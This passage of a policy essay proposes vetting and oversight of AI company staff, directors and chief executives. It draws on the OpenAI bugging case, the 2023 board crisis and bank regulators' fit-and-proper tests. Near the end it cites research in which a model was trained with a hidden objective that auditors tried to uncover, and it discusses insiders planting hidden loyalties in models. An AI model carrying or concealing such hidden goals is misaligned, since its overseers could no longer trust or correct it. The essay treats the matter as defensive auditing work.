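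The Just Security article, published in July, proposed grading the checks by how much damage a person's access could do:

- Most employees would face only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists.
- People who use unreleased models, or test whether models can help with weapons or hacking, would also answer questions about continuing ties to certain countries, such as regular travel or business interests.
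- The few who could move model weights or disable a model's safeguards would complete a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting, with an assessment adapted from the federal clearance guidelines.

This is a sensible way to allocate effort, and a company could use the same grades in a screen for malevolence. But the factors the article picks out from the clearance guidelines are foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. The guidelines also cover manipulative and exploitative behaviour, so a company that adopted all of them would come slightly closer to screening for dark traits. The proposal as it stands would be unlikely to flag an American researcher who has no debts but enjoys being cruel to colleagues.

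### The recorder behind the television

On 30 September, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recorder in a conference room in San Francisco. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reports that it was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, and that executives used the room to meet and to brief government officials. Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen with US permanent residence, on 9 October, and the company fired him.

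Prosecutors charged him with illegally intercepting conversations. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. In a later filing, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI in September, and that he had been in frequent contact with people connected to the Saudi government. He denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to its government, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. The indictment does not accuse him of stealing trade secrets or of economic espionage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*. By 3 December he was free on a $1 million bond, which prosecutors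 were asking the court to revoke, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

The engineer joined OpenAI in July 2025, more than a year before the alleged recordings, so even a thorough check at hiring might have found nothing. In an article carried by Mint, the head of a security start-up says that companies traditionally verify who someone is and then trust what they do, which misses threats that develop later. Monitoring had a better chance of finding something because, according to a court filing, the engineer used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Such searches can have innocent explanations, but a company can log them and ask the employee about them.

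Former employees told Reuters they were not surprised by the discovery. Reuters reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that staff had been warning OpenAI's leaders and board about weak security since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. The company kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see the details of projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says the repository does not hold model weights and that it keeps its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls. It also says it had no sign that the engineer improperly took weights, source code or customer data.

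Some of OpenAI's security changes began before the recorder was found. In August, the executive in charge of securing its internal systems moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, one person told Reuters. The company says it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools, and in November it announced more work on its defences. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have also been advertising for counter-intelligence specialists. In training sessions, OpenAI warns staff about strangers who befriend them at playgrounds or try to seduce them.

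All these measures address espionage and hacking. They might stop an employee from stealing the weights, whatever the employee's character, but none of them would reveal that a manager enjoys frightening people. Vetting staff doesn't stop every theft either, because outsiders can break into the accounts of trustworthy employees. In July, three outside researchers used one of Anthropic's models to break into the accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached the shared repository.

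### Who checks the chief executive

Security staff work for the executives whose conduct may need checking. "Security teams don't have a veto," a recruiter of security chiefs told Reuters, adding that executives will do what they want. A board has to check the chief executive, as OpenAI's board tried to do in November 2023.

On 17 November, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They gave few details. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to reinstate him as chief executive under a mostly new board. Helen Toner, a director who lost her seat, said in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board and in some cases lied to it. She alleged that he had given it inaccurate information about safety processes, and that two executives had described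 his behaviour to directors as psychological abuse. Altman said he disagreed with her recollection of events.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, they concluded that the firing was caused by a breakdown in trust, not by concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed the allegations that Toner later made in public.

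Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted for the removal, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in October 2025. At the request of independent directors, he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He testified that much of the evidence had come from one colleague, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of her claims with the other people involved. He also said the board had rushed the process and lacked experience.

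The episode shows how a board can mishandle informants, although it doesn't establish what Altman's character is like, and the dispute over what happened remains unresolved. The directors relied heavily on a few senior people, whereas an outside assessor could have interviewed a broader range of former subordinates. An assessment before the crisis would also have given Altman a chance to answer specific claims. Better evidence might still not have kept him out, because the staff and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, wanted him back. When a board faces such opposition, it may be unable in practice to use its legal right to remove a chief executive.

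In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models, give an internal team the power to check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and appoint an independent committee of directors to oversee the rest. The commitments cover the technology and its controls, and none requires a company to examine the character or past conduct of its leaders.

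The committee of directors could still be useful because it will hear from the internal team and the outside auditor, and may learn that a chief executive has been overruling them. A company could also have the committee handle staff complaints about senior executives without changing the accord. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common, government-appointed auditor. A chief executive who influences the choice of directors and auditors can favor people who are unlikely to challenge the executive's decisions.

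### How regulators approve bank directors

Banking offers a stronger model, because a regulator can keep someone out of the top job. In Britain, a person who wants to run a bank normally needs approval from both the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) before starting work. The burden of proof is on the bank, which has to satisfy the regulators that its candidate is "fit and proper". In the euro area, the European Central Bank assesses the directors of more than 100 of the largest banks.

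| | Britain | Euro area's largest banks |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Honesty, integrity and reputation; competence; financial soundness | Experience; reputation; conflicts of interest and independence of mind; time for the job; fit with the rest of the board |
| Main evidence | Criminal record check, references from employers over the past six years, a statement of the post's duties, sometimes an interview | Questionnaire, CV, criminal and regulatory records, interviews for the most important posts |
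| Possible results | Approval, approval with conditions or a time limit, refusal | Approval, approval with conditions, refusal |
| Challenge | Independent tribunal | Internal review, then the EU's courts |

Formal refusals are rare in both systems. Banks often withdraw a candidate when a regulator raises doubts, so the refusal rate is a poor measure of how strict the regulators are. It is also hard to tell how many bad appointments the process deters.

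Britain's vetting of bankers has had some obvious failures. In 2010, an earlier regulator approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience, as chairman of the Co-operative Bank. In 2013, the bank disclosed a £1.5 billion capital shortfall. Parliament later replaced the approval system for senior bankers with a tougher one, which took effect in 2016.

The case of Jes Staley, who became chief executive of Barclays in 2015, shows that supervision after appointment can address specific conduct and let the person contest each finding, but can be slow. In 2016, he tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a colleague. Regulators fined him about £642,000 in 2018 but let him keep his job. In 2023, the Financial Conduct Authority decided to ban him from senior posts in finance over a misleading letter the bank had sent it about his relationship with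 the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025, more than three years after he had left Barclays.

Such a system could miss a callous AI executive. The invented mining executive, who scored 14 out of 16 for personality on the PCL-R, would probably pass. He has no convictions, his finances are sound, and he knows his industry. The bank regulators' forms would reveal the hidden safety report only if his former employer had discovered it and put it in a reference. Without independent interviews with former subordinates, the system would reveal little about callousness.

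British bank regulation has two features worth copying. Former employers must answer questions about misconduct and update a reference if they later discover something serious. Regulators also treat serious bullying of colleagues as relevant to fitness, so cruelty at work can count against a candidate without anyone having to measure a personality trait.

The system is hard to copy mainly because a bank needs a licence to operate and an American AI developer doesn't. If a regulator found the head of an AI company unfit, the company could ignore the finding. A new law could make approval of a company's head a condition of training models above a certain size or selling them to the government, but it would also give officials a say in who runs the most powerful companies in the country. To limit the risk of abuse, the decision should belong to a body that no single official can appoint, with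 the same safeguards as a screen for any other appointed post.

### A design by post

Screening should focus mostly on the few posts where one person can do great harm. Suppose an AI company has 4,000 staff, of whom 12 can copy model weights and 60 others can alter how models are trained. It also has nine directors, including the chief executive. Spending 80 hours investigating each director and 20 hours on each of those 72 staff would take 2,160 hours, about a year's work for one investigator. Spending 20 hours on every employee would take 80,000 hours, about a year's work for 40 investigators, and would produce far more false alarms.

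The table shows what each post needs most.

| Post | Record checks | Informants | Monitoring | Shared control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight access | Past jobs, debts, conflicts of interest, foreign ties | Two or three former colleagues | Log every access; block large transfers | A second person approves every copy |
| Training control | The same, plus past research misconduct | Four or five former colleagues, asked about deceit | Log all changes; audit models for hidden loyalties | A separate team approves changes |
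| Chief executive | Lawsuits, settlements, upheld complaints, safety incidents | At least ten people, mostly former subordinates | Complaints and audit results go straight to the board | Board approves dismissing safety staff or overriding a safety halt |
| Board member | Financial and personal ties to the chief executive | People who served on earlier boards with the candidate | Outside review of the board's work every two years | Different bodies choose different directors |

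To protect model weights, a developer should prioritize shared control over access, because it works whatever a thief's motive. The developer should also try to limit access to fewer than 12 people. Record checks can find debts or a previous theft, and monitoring may catch an employee who was honest when hired but is later blackmailed.

Training is harder to control, because an approver can read a change to the code and still miss its effect on the model. The company therefore has to examine the finished model too. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a fourth, which could use the model but had no such access, failed. This is encouraging, but the goal was not a loyalty to one person, and an insider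 with months to prepare might hide such a loyalty better. The company could test its auditors regularly by having a trusted group plant a harmless loyalty in a copy of each major model for them to find. The auditors must not report to whoever controls the training, and the chief executive should not be able to exempt a model from examination.

Informants matter most in screening the chief executive, because a person who reaches that post has usually had power over other people for years. Someone who steals model weights, by contrast, may have done nothing like it before. An outside firm should interview a candidate's former subordinates before the appointment. For a chief executive already in the post, the board could commission new interviews every three years, so that an inquiry wouldn't signal a crisis. A chief executive who can't dismiss the head of safety on his own authority will also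 find it harder to hide what he is doing.

Directors are more likely to fail by deferring to the chief executive than by being cruel, so the most important evidence about them is their financial and personal ties to the chief executive. A director who owes his fortune to the chief executive, or invests in the same start-ups, has a reason not to ask questions. Bank supervisors' test of independence of mind suits this role well. Directors also need their own budget for investigators and lawyers, and a plan for running the company if they remove the chief executive. OpenAI's directors had the votes to fire Altman but had no successor the staff would accept.

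### Talent, nationality, dissent and founders

Strict vetting may drive good researchers away. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. It also cites a count in which 38 per cent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had first degrees from China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier, and warns that China actively recruits such people. This is a serious objection to blanket bans like the one in June. It is a much weaker objection to checking 81 people in a company of 4,000, though some of those 81 would be the hardest to replace.

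Nationality is also a poor guide to malevolence. After the arrest at OpenAI, an advocacy group called Humans First warned that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information, according to a second article in Mint. A foreign government may put pressure on a citizen whose family it can reach, which is a reason to ask about that person's ties but not to think him callous. Just Security argues for judging each case by contacts and conduct, but even this standard will burden some people more than others. A researcher who phones her parents in Shanghai every week, for example, has continuing contacts abroad. A company should therefore run its checks for espionage separately from its checks for cruelty and deceit, so that foreign relatives never count as evidence of bad character.

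Managers could also use vetting to silence critics. In 2023, the OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo warning that China could infiltrate the company, and shared it with some board members. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, accusing him of leaking information. He disputed this and said the company had told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to it. Whoever is right, a company that can label a critic a security risk can easily dismiss him. The company should have to base that label on an act that an independent panel can verify, and reporting a concern to the board should never be grounds for it.

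Contracts can also stop the best informants from speaking. Until May 2024, OpenAI used leaving agreements under which former staff could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. It dropped the terms after journalists reported them, and Altman said he was embarrassed by them. An assessor who interviewed former subordinates bound by these agreements might have mistaken their silence for approval. A company that wants honest accounts from former staff must first release them from any promise not to speak.

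Founders' voting rights are the hardest obstacle to screening. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders together hold just over half at its parent company, Alphabet. A board that found a controlling founder unfit could remove him as chief executive, but he could then replace the board. OpenAI and Anthropic are less exposed to this problem because a foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and a trust can choose most of Anthropic's.

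A board can investigate a founder who holds most of the votes only for as long as he allows it. In Britain and the euro area, anyone who wants to acquire 10 per cent or more of a bank's shares or votes must first get approval from regulators, who consider the buyer's reputation. A similar law for AI developers could require a founder with a poor record of conduct to give up some of his votes or hand them to independent trustees. Existing founders would oppose it, and a legislature would have to decide whether it applied to shares they already owned.
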